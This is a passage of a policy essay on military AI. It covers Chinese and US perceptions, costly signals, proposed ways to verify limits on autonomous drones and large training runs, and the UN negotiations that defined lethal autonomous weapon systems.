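Bresnick picked articles about obstacles, so they show what worried Chinese experts but not how common the worry was. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of the 59 articles. Authors with access to secret work would be unlikely to discuss it, and others may censor themselves. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as evidence of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but it could mean treating a routine suggestion as an admission of weakness.

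*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* uses a broader sample of 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Chinese authors treat it as a benchmark and a model to copy, and write more about catching up with it than about overtaking it. These findings agree with Bresnick's, but both studies searched the same database and may include some of the same articles, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People who write about military AI also tend to be enthusiasts, and engineers who want funding have a reason to say that China is behind.

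Different samples of Chinese writing on military AI can give opposite impressions. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI could make war between major powers more likely or harder to control. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications between January 2024 and July 2025, and found little about escalation or loss of control over AI. Chinese opinion may have changed, but the searches also differed. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would naturally turn up people worried about escalation. Wang and colleagues drew on military journals, which mostly discussed finding and striking targets faster. An American negotiator who had read only one study could badly misjudge how much Chinese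 officers had thought about the danger.

Chinese researchers also have to interpret American forces from outside. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that Kuang Lasheng of the PLA's Academy of Military Science argues American AI was able to speed up targeting in Iran because years of spying and rehearsal had supplied it with data. If so, anyone who credits the software alone will overrate it. But Chinese researchers mostly read the war as confirming ideas they already held, and so much happens in a war that it can seem to confirm many different ideas.

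Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in US national security and economics. None was confident they could predict how AI would change international security. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought its military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, which an analyst counting chips would miss. The paper names 18 interviewees, all at American institutions and one at OpenAI itself. OpenAI has an interest in people regarding AI as important. The paper gives themes and quotations but not how many interviewees held each view. It is better evidence that well-placed Americans are uncertain than of what they think about China.

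If experts in both countries think they are behind, they at least avoid the overconfidence in Fearon's example. The countries may still race, because each sees its own spending as catching up and the other's as a threat.

### Civilian models and military intentions

Even with a complete list of its rival's AI models, a state might not know what they are for. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that this adaptability blurs the line between civilian and military AI at every stage. The same chips can run climate models or war simulations. A trained model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, and software that plans commercial deliveries can plan military ones.

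Hickey therefore asks how much it costs to convert a civilian system and how long it takes. If state B needed two years to turn a parcel-delivery model into one that directs drones, state A could feel fairly safe while B used the model only for deliveries. If B needed two weeks, A might treat B's whole software industry as a weapons programme.

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) observes that it is easier to lie about a technology that leaves little evidence of its purpose. The paper suggests that states share the results of tests, including attempts to make a model misbehave, because the results show what the model does without revealing how its developers built it. Such tests give only a partial picture, since nobody has time to test for everything a model might do.

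B could also send a costly signal, meaning one that a state planning to cheat would find expensive. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, sorts such signals by when the sender pays:

- **Tying hands.** The sender pays later if it breaks its word. B's president might promise parliament that an operator will approve every attack.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the start. B might build an expensive test range.
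- **Instalment costs.** The sender keeps paying. B might fund yearly audits of its drone units.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays at the start but can earn some of it back. B might redesign its software so that operators can see why it chose a target, and make fewer mistakes as a result.

Expense alone doesn't make a signal convincing, because a test range costs the same whether B wants safer drones or deadlier ones. The president's promise is more convincing if journalists and opposition politicians could find out that it was false. A better signal would be to build the drones without a processor powerful enough to recognise targets. B would give up little by doing this if it always meant to keep an operator in charge, but a great deal if it planned to fight through jamming. A could check any drone that crashed on its territory. B could still fit cheap processors before a war, but opening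 up thousands of drones takes longer than sending them an update, so A might get some warning.

### Whether AI will make rivals easier to read

AI lets analysts read far more of what their rivals publish. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate the 9,000 Chinese requests and extract the main details, then checked many of them by hand. The PLA wants similar tools, including systems that predict political events from news and social media. The security company Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA is probably already using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work.

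Pruet and colleagues think AI could both expose old secrets and make new ones harder to find. It might work out a hidden fact from many public ones, or rediscover a scientific secret without spying. But research that once needed test sites and large teams might move into a data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing.

AI also makes deception easier. B could publish thousands of fake tenders and articles hinting at a drone programme that doesn't exist, and A's software might treat their agreement as confirmation. Hickey expects the overall effect to depend on whether better analysis outweighs the greater volume of unreliable material.

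States may also publish less, as the Pentagon did when it took down its weapons-testing reports. If other governments do the same, analysts will have less published material to study, even though their tools will be better.

AI-assisted intelligence can be correct and still leave only one side informed. Suppose state A uses software to analyze radio traffic and learns that state B's drones still wait for approval. A can worry a little less, but it won't tell B how it knows, because B might then disguise the traffic. The two states therefore still lack a common understanding.

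## How compliance with limits on military AI could be checked

A spy may discover which mode a rival's drones run in, but the spy's government can rarely disclose this without exposing its source. If two states want a limit that both can rely on, each will probably have to give the other, or an international inspectorate, access to something it would rather keep secret. What that is depends on the limit.

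| What inspectors must observe | Example of a limit | Best available method | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical feature | No armed drones at all | Look for weapon mounts during visits to bases and exercises | Many states already own armed drones and want to keep them |
| A software function | No drone whose AI can give the order to fire | Inspect only the part that releases the weapon | The owner can change the code afterwards |
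| The human's part in an attack | A person approves every attack | Check sealed records after the event | The record may be false before anyone seals it |
| The computation used to train a model | No undeclared training run above a certain size | Count chips and account for their use | Small models need too little computation to notice |

Inspectors could check larger drones for compliance with a ban on all armed drones, because the armed ones have visible bomb bays or mounting points under the wings (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). A US government commission quoted in the paper called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", which is too sweeping for such a ban. Small drones would be harder to check, since soldiers can strap a warhead to a civilian quadcopter. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, thinks a ban on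 all armed drones would be best for both security and verification, but about 40 countries already have them.

### What a drone's AI can command

To check a ban on autonomous firing, inspectors could read all of a drone's code, but they would learn its secrets and might still not understand it. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers can't yet explain the inner workings of a neural network in a way that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Mittelsteadt's CSET report *AI Verification* (2021) instead proposes checking what the AI can command, which inspectors can find out without knowing how the AI works.

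To check whether AI could control a drone's weapon, Mittelsteadt divides the drone into subsystems. Inspectors can't examine most of them, including the operating system and the target-recognition program, and they assume that AI may control anything in these "quarantine zones". They can fully examine the subsystem that releases the weapon, which is a "verification zone", and they trace every route by which an order to fire can reach it. If any route starts in a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that AI controls the weapon.

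The owner can block such routes by leaving out the wiring or by installing a checkpoint, which is a short program that accepts only certain orders from certain sources. For example, a checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but reject an order to fire unless it came from the operator. Inspectors would have to read only the code for the checkpoint and the firing subsystem.

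This could work on B's drone if its designers planned for it. If the drone attacks by diving into its target, flying is hard to separate from attacking, so the checkpoint would have to control the fuse and arm the warhead only after a coded signal from the operator. Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate, and that states would probably have to introduce the design gradually as they build new weapons. Openness also creates a risk of hacking, because an inspector who learns how the drone recognises a genuine approval has learned part of what an enemy would need to forge one.

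Even a perfect checkpoint proves only that the order came from the control station. A program at the station could have sent it.

A simpler method is for inspectors to look for AI chips. If the subsystem that releases the weapon has none, and isn't connected to a subsystem that does, AI probably doesn't control the release. Mittelsteadt thought in 2021 that specialised chips might make most AI systems easy to recognise within five years, but warned that small drones could run AI on ordinary processors. The warning has proved more accurate than the forecast, since some Russian drones use cheap single-board computers.

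Inspectors also need to know whether the code stays the same after they leave. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. Mittelsteadt runs the whole Book of Genesis through a common hash function and gets 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the string. An inspector can therefore keep the hash of a drone's code without keeping the code, and compare it with a new hash on the next visit.

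A mismatched hash shows that the code has changed but not whether the change broke the rule. If the hash covered all of B's software, every update to help the drone recognise tanks in snow would look like possible cheating. Hashing only the checkpoint would avoid most of these alarms, since that code should rarely need to change. But B could still load forbidden code the day after a visit and restore the old version before the next one. Mittelsteadt suggests a device on the drone that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result, but inspectors would have to be sure that B wasn't feeding the device a saved copy of the legal version.

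Another proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off. A sensor would record a drone's normal pattern and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. In Pentagon-funded research, this method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But power lines, worn circuits and jamming equipment also affect the radiation, and A's and B's drones would be jammed for much of a war. B might also object to the sensor because the radiation can reveal some of the drone's code. Mittelsteadt offers all these methods as ideas for engineers to develop, and none is ready for inspectors to use.

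### Sealed records of each attack

Two physicists proposed a way to check the human's part. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. They would instead have each side prove, after an attack, that a person ordered it. In the two-drone example, the scheme would work like this:

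1. B registers its drones with an inspectorate that the treaty has set up. Control stations and drones carry "glass boxes", recorders whose design is public so that both sides know what they collect.
2. During an attack, B's control station records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands and screen. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander are. They might each hold a physical key without which the drone doesn't work.
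3. When the operator orders the attack, the station's glass box computes a hash of this record and stores it with the exact time. B keeps the record itself.
4. The glass box on the drone notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data. The station then sends the drone its hash and time, and the drone's box stores those too, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. The inspectorate collects the hashes on regular visits. Altmann's 2024 version also allows B to send them over a secure link.
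6. Months later, the inspectorate chooses some attacks and asks B for the full records. It hashes what B hands over and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

If the two match, B has not altered the record since the attack. The inspectorate holds the hash before anyone asks about the attack, so B can't replace the record with a more favorable one once it knows it is under suspicion.

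Altmann suggests that the inspectorate wait to check attack records until they would no longer help the enemy, though probably not much more than a year. The inspectorate could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those with a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than the attacker could have operators for. Altmann expects the cost to be small because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

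Suppose one of B's drones destroys a lorry on A's side of the border. The record shows that the operator saw the lorry at 14:05:02 and approved the attack at 14:05:11, and the drone's box shows that it fired at 14:05:20. The approval came before the shot, so the drone could have been acting on it. The record also shows that the operator had nine seconds to look at the lorry before approving the attack. Armies that insist a human is always in control rarely publish that figure. If the inspectorate reported it for a thousand attacks, A and B could argue about what counts as approval using the same data.

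But the video can't show whether the operator understood the picture. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and video of someone's hands doesn't show what that person relied on.

### How B could cheat

B might occasionally use autonomous mode and hope that the inspectorate doesn't request the records of those attacks. Suppose B makes 1,000 recorded attacks in a year, 20 of them without a human decision, and the inspectorate requests 100 records at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the 20 is about 88%. That is a good deterrent if the records of autonomous attacks look different from those of lawful ones, so B would try to make them look the same.

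The hash proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but not that the record was true to begin with. B could let the software choose the target while an operator presses "approve" at every prompt. The video would be genuine, but the operator's approval would be meaningless. B could also feed the glass box an artificial video, which would have been difficult in 2013 but is much easier now that AI can generate realistic footage. Inspectors could seal the camera inside the box, but they would still have to make sure that it was filming a person and not a screen.

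Jamming can leave even an honest user's records incomplete. If A jams the radio just after B's operator approves an attack, the drone may hit its target without ever receiving the station's hash. If the drone destroys itself, its glass box is lost too. For such weapons, Altmann would have the drone send its data to the station just before the attack, but this also requires a working link. Suppose jamming leaves 300 of B's 1,000 records incomplete. If the 20 autonomous attacks are among them, the inspectors have no obvious way to identify them. They must either tolerate the gaps or accuse B of 300 violations.

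B could also launch drones it never registered. A would know it had been hit, and the inspectorate would find no matching record, but B could deny that the drones were its own.

The most serious way to cheat is to comply until a major war starts. B could keep an autonomous version of the software on a server, install it when the war begins and stop answering the inspectorate's letters. A check made months later would not help A win that war.

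Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. This argument is persuasive for weapons such as a swarm that hunts tanks over a wide area, but weaker for B's drone, because using the drone in approval mode also tests its recognition program. Each time the program proposes a target and the operator accepts or rejects it, B learns whether the program would have been right. After a few thousand lawful missions, B would know quite well how the program performs on its own.

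The scheme also gives away slightly more than its designers suggest. The hashes would be gibberish to a thief who stole the database, as the designers write, but the times stored with them would show how often B attacks and when its operators are busiest. An inspector also needs the complete file to check its hash, so if B wants to hand over the operator's commands but hold back the video, which would show how good its cameras are, it has to hash the two separately from the start.

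### Monitoring large training runs

The most detailed recent work on verification concerns the training of large AI models, because training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than code. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that each state used its declared chips as it said and that it has no large hidden stock of others.

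To check compliance, inspectors would first visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips.

The next step is to account for how the chips are used. Suppose B has a data centre with 10,000 chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. B declares what it ran, and inspectors check the declaration by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If they can confirm 95% of the total, 1.08 million chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But five such data centres would together have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours,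 and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | Where the declared chips are | Usable now if states grant access |
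| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | False declarations and hidden sites | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Needs research |
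| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs research |
| Records that the chips make themselves | What each chip ran | Needs research and perhaps new chips |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. For example, a chip that reports its location signs the report with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

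More recent work has added designs but hasn't removed this difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rivals could quickly add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data. This is much like sealing the record of a drone attack, with the same advantage that the owner keeps the data until someone asks for it.

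A would learn little about B's drones from any of this. Baker and colleagues deal only with thousands of advanced chips running for months. Suppose B can train its recognition program on eight chips in a week. That takes 1,344 chip-hours, so the unexplained 5% at the single data centre above would be enough to train the program about 800 times. B might also start from a model that anyone can download. The forbidden feature in the two-drone example needs no training, since a few lines of ordinary code control whether the drone waits for an operator.

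Monitoring could be more useful for the large language models that military staffs use for intelligence and planning. Two states might agree that such a model must pass certain tests before an army adopts it. Scher and Thiergart describe how a protected area of a chip could run the tests without showing the model to the examiners or the test questions to the model's owner. A hash could then show that the army was using the model that had passed. They doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined state, and the tests may fail to measure what matters. The hash also wouldn't show what officers did with the model's advice.

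### When better monitoring is also better spying

Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring instruments can make arms control agreements harder to reach, as well as easier, because the inspected state has to worry about what the instruments pick up beyond what the agreement covers.

**Unilateral monitoring** means gathering information about another state without needing its consent. Better unilateral monitoring makes agreements easier because the other side doesn't have to reveal anything extra. Cheap small satellites are a good example. A state that finds a violation in commercial satellite images can also publish them without exposing its own spy satellites.

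**Demonstrable control** means the two sides can restrict what an instrument collects and can both see that the restriction works. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution does well on this measure, but a human inspector does worse because nobody can control where the inspector looks or check what the inspector remembers. Older, simpler instruments often do better than advanced ones because both sides know what they can do and neither has to reveal a secret design.

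A technology can make agreements harder by helping a state hide violations, or easier by helping it hide unrelated secrets. Most technologies probably do some of both.

By this standard, the glass box looks better than the radiation sensor, although neither exists as a finished product. The box has a public design and passes on little more than hashes and times. The sensor might pick up parts of the code, and B would have trouble confirming that it didn't.

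Vaynman expects agreements to be less likely when states use AI to monitor compliance. AI speeds up analysis, but the inspected state can't know what a secret algorithm will extract from the data, and AI also helps states that cheat produce convincing fakes.

Daley argued in August 2026 that such problems make each other worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Neither country would have to stop its runs, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Inspectors checking a declaration might ask for information on a data centre's chips, network traffic and workload. They could use the same information to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computers for a war.

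An inspected state that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which makes its rival less certain that it complies. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did in the 1960s. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI doesn't necessarily help, because a program that detects cheating in power readings can also find secrets in them. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data in ten years with better software.

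The loop Daley describes is a risk rather than a certainty. The opposite happened in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, where fear of espionage led the United States to accept a lower standard of proof, which helped make a treaty possible. The treaty was also easier to reach because inspectors could count missiles and watch a factory gate. Daley's loop seems more likely where a small gap in the evidence could hide something decisive, as it might with advanced AI.

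To slow the loop, Daley proposes that monitoring should have a property he calls filterability. The method itself should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see would not be enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state what each method can reveal, then test what leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

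Nuclear verification offers a physical example of how to check a weapon while limiting what inspectors learn about it. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, inspectors can send a beam of neutrons through it and measure which ones get through. Earlier versions recorded the full spectrum of neutron energies, which could reveal secrets of the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that counts neutrons only within chosen energy ranges. Its circuit never produces the full spectrum, so nobody has to trust an inspector to delete it.

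Software may allow similar checks. An article in *Lawfare* argues that the United States and China could use "privacy-preserving" computation to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. One state would run an agreed program on its secret data, and the other would see only the result and proof that the right program had run on the right data. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside a protected area of a computer examines private code and answers an auditor's questions about it. A cap on the number of questions limits the possible leak to about 80 bits per session.

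Eighty bits is very little compared with a whole program but enough for a ten-character password. After a hundred sessions, the limit would be about a thousand characters, so Daley wants designers to test for repeated questions. The method also depends on how well the language model reads code.

Daley also mentions recent experiments on "minimal disclosure", which measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He gives no results, and cautions that the work doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. No filter can control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

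### How much checking is enough

Most of these objections assume that a limit requires near-certain detection of violations. Mittelsteadt cites a less demanding standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By that standard, one autonomous attack by B would matter less than 10,000 drones ready to attack on their own. Mittelsteadt adds that a weaker check can still discourage cheating if the cheater can't be sure of escaping detection.

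Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a weaker check can be enough when there is less to gain from cheating. Gubrud and Altmann argue similarly in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that no state would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". When they first proposed the scheme, the benefits of autonomy were mostly hypothetical. Since then, Ukraine and Russia have spent heavily on drones that can keep operating when their radio link fails. The size of the advantage is still uncertain, but A and B could no longer assume that it is small.

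Other limits survive with no checking. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. States regularly respect these bans, although the agreements contain no means of enforcing compliance. But an army gives up little by doing without such weapons, so the bans are better precedents for limits that a state would want even if its rival cheated than for limits that could make it lose a battle. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This may be a limit that each would want regardless of the other, since neither country gains much by letting a machine decide.

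Partial checking of a rule on approving drone attacks would probably work better in peacetime and small clashes than in a major war. In a border skirmish, B gains little from autonomous mode and has a reputation to lose, so an 88% chance of exposure within a year could well deter it. If B expects to lose a war next week, the risk that an inspectorate will expose it next year won't deter it. A limit that held only in skirmishes could still be worth having, because it might stop a skirmish from growing into a war.

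Inspections on demand also require a government willing to accuse another of cheating. AMC Insights (2026) observes that states tend not to demand an inspection they are entitled to when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. Altmann's random selection of attacks has the same advantage, because the inspectorate can ask B for a record without any government having to accuse B.

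### Trying the methods together

The sealed-record scheme appears never to have had a public field trial. Eleven years after first proposing it, Altmann still left it to others to build the glass boxes, test them in simulations and study how states might cheat. The closest thing to a trial of confidential checking involved civilian AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated a small language model in protected hardware without either side having to show its secrets to the other, but that the technique must become much more efficient before it can handle the largest models.

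Altmann suggests that tests on real hardware follow the example of several joint projects on nuclear verification, including one in which British and Norwegian experts practised checking the dismantling of a mock warhead. Daley also wants joint tests of AI monitoring, but in short cycles, so that they don't take two decades as the seismologists' work on nuclear tests did. Governments could start with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Participants would measure what a system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Daley also wants them to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, so that opponents of a treaty can't invent a new one each time it is close to agreement.

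States could begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they could voluntarily submit hashes of their records to a trusted intermediary. If one state later accused another of an autonomous attack, the accused state could release its record, and the intermediary could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

A joint trial for A and B might consist of 300 practice attacks. One team secretly makes 30 of them in autonomous mode and forges the records, and a mixed team of inspectors tries to find them. Suppose the inspectors catch 24 of the 30 but also flag 27 of the 270 accurately recorded attacks. They have detected 80% of the cheating, but more than half of their accusations (27 of 51) are wrong. Both governments would then know that the method isn't accurate enough to justify punishment, though it might be good enough to decide which attacks deserve a closer look. They could run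 the trial on a commercial drone that neither army uses, so that any weaknesses they found would be of little use in a war between them.

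## Whether states are converging: surveys, consultations and negotiations

Two governments can compare their views on military AI long before either allows inspections of its drones. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. More recently, governments have also answered a survey, attended regional consultations and signed declarations at summits. Some of these efforts have produced agreed wording, but it is hard to tell whether the wording reflects shared beliefs about the weapons, and whether states that did share those beliefs would accept limits.

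### A survey of diplomats

In May 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a closed workshop for delegates from a selection of countries in every UN regional group. The delegates considered 16 ways of building confidence about AI and scored each from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reports the average scores, including these:

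| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on how states review the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
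| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable measure was one that each state can carry out alone and that reveals little to a rival. The delegates expected agreed principles for high-risk uses to have the most impact, but found them less acceptable, perhaps because they would involve a commitment. They were also more willing to pay for training in legal reviews (3.3) than to publish how their own reviews work (3.0). Talks between armed forces, which commit nobody to anything, scored well on both impact and acceptability.

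Small differences in these scores mean little. Among 20 delegates, one person changing a score from 4 to 2 lowers the average by 0.1. Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The averages also hide disagreements, since some delegates gave high scores to the new institutions that ranked last on average.

Self-reported views are good evidence of what officials are comfortable saying but weaker evidence of what governments will do, because a delegate gives up nothing by rating the exchange of testing practices at 4. The published results also don't name countries. If A's and B's delegates had both given military talks the top score, neither government would have learned this about the other, so a survey can show agreement without creating a common understanding.

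### From consultations to signatures

UNIDIR also facilitated five regional consultations in 2025, starting in Seoul in May and ending in New York in December. They prepared for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) found that states increasingly shared concerns, including complying with international law, reducing risks, working with industry and turning principles into practice. States still differed widely in their access to expertise, data and infrastructure, which affected how they saw the risks.

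Governments can agree on a list of concerns and still disagree about every item on it. For example, two governments can both name compliance with international law as a priority even if one thinks existing law is enough and the other wants a new treaty.

At the summit itself, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding set of principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at the Seoul summit in 2024. Some of the countries that didn't sign in A Coruña may have objected to the forum more than the content, since Afina reports that many states would rather hold such discussions at the UN.

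The signatories agreed to share information about their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Each government decides for itself what meets that condition, so none has to reveal a weakness, which probably made the agreement easier to sign. The condition also makes silence hard to interpret. If B publishes nothing about how it reviews its drones, the details may be sensitive, or B may not review them at all. Even if B fully disclosed its oversight arrangements, A would learn who oversees the drones but not how the drones behave when they lose radio contact.

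The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has the same weakness. The United States launched it at the first summit in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, but each decides what is appropriate. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage when it revised the text in November 2023.

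A standard annual form would make such promises more informative. Each state could report how many AI systems it had reviewed, how many it had sent back for changes, and which questions it was declining to answer. B could keep the names of its systems secret, but A would know what B was withholding. But many states might not submit the form. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed decades ago to submit annual forms on their laboratories and research, and for most of that time fewer than half did so in any given year.

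### Defining an autonomous weapon

The Geneva talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The group works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. For most of this period the parties could not agree on how to define the weapons they were discussing.

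| Source | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Does it cover a drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can call back? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 directive | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | A weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Yes |
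| Russia, 2022 working paper | A fully autonomous unmanned system, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator | Probably not |
| China, 2018 working paper | A lethal weapon that operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Its description covered only weapons that nobody can stop, which few commanders want, so the ban would have restricted armies little. China later distinguished between unacceptable autonomous weapons, which have all the features in that description, and acceptable ones, which remain under human control. Governments that understood the technology equally well could still have chosen different definitions, because a definition determines which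 weapons a later rule would restrict.

In October 2025, Liu (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*) expected that disagreement over definitions and human control might prevent consensus. But on 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report with an agreed description of these weapons. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" in paragraph 25 covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

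Before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood these words. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that what a system can do matters, not what its designers built it for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

Under this definition, B's drone would apparently count as an autonomous weapon even in approval mode, because it can attack on its own. B could not change that by promising to leave autonomous mode off. It is less clear whether the drone would still count if B deleted the autonomous software but could reload it within an hour.

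The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". Suppose one of B's officers sees six tanks on a road and sends a drone to attack them. A drone that could do only this would probably fall outside the definition, because a person had already picked the group. A drone that an officer can authorize to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls within the definition, because the drone selects the targets. If A and B both accept this explanation, they have settled one of the misunderstandings that could have made B's first attack in the valley look like cheating.

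Other parts are less settled. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. EJIL: Talk! argues that the looser phrase "operating together" could include parts that a weapon doesn't need in order to work. In a network, a camera on one vehicle might find a target, a program elsewhere might confirm it, and the closest weapon might fire. The combination could change from one attack to the next, so a state might not be able to say in advance which of its equipment is an autonomous weapon. This would be a problem for a treaty that required states to count or declare such weapons.

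The chair's wording is also slightly narrower than the American directive's, because it adds "identify" to "select and engage" (both quoted in Sari 2026). A government could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person identifies the target and the machine selects and engages it. The ICRC nevertheless called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and warned states against narrowing it.

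### What the agreement left out

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text. The convention has 128 parties, and consensus means only that none of them objected. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the description can be revised and that the report creates no new obligations. It added that the report does not require states to share source code or training data.

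The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, gives an idea of how the chair reached consensus. He removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing, and later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

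A list that France gave at a preparatory meeting the following week is more revealing. In the transcript, published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the French delegate names four subjects that the report doesn't cover and that need more work. They are legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests, and how to apply accountability in practice.

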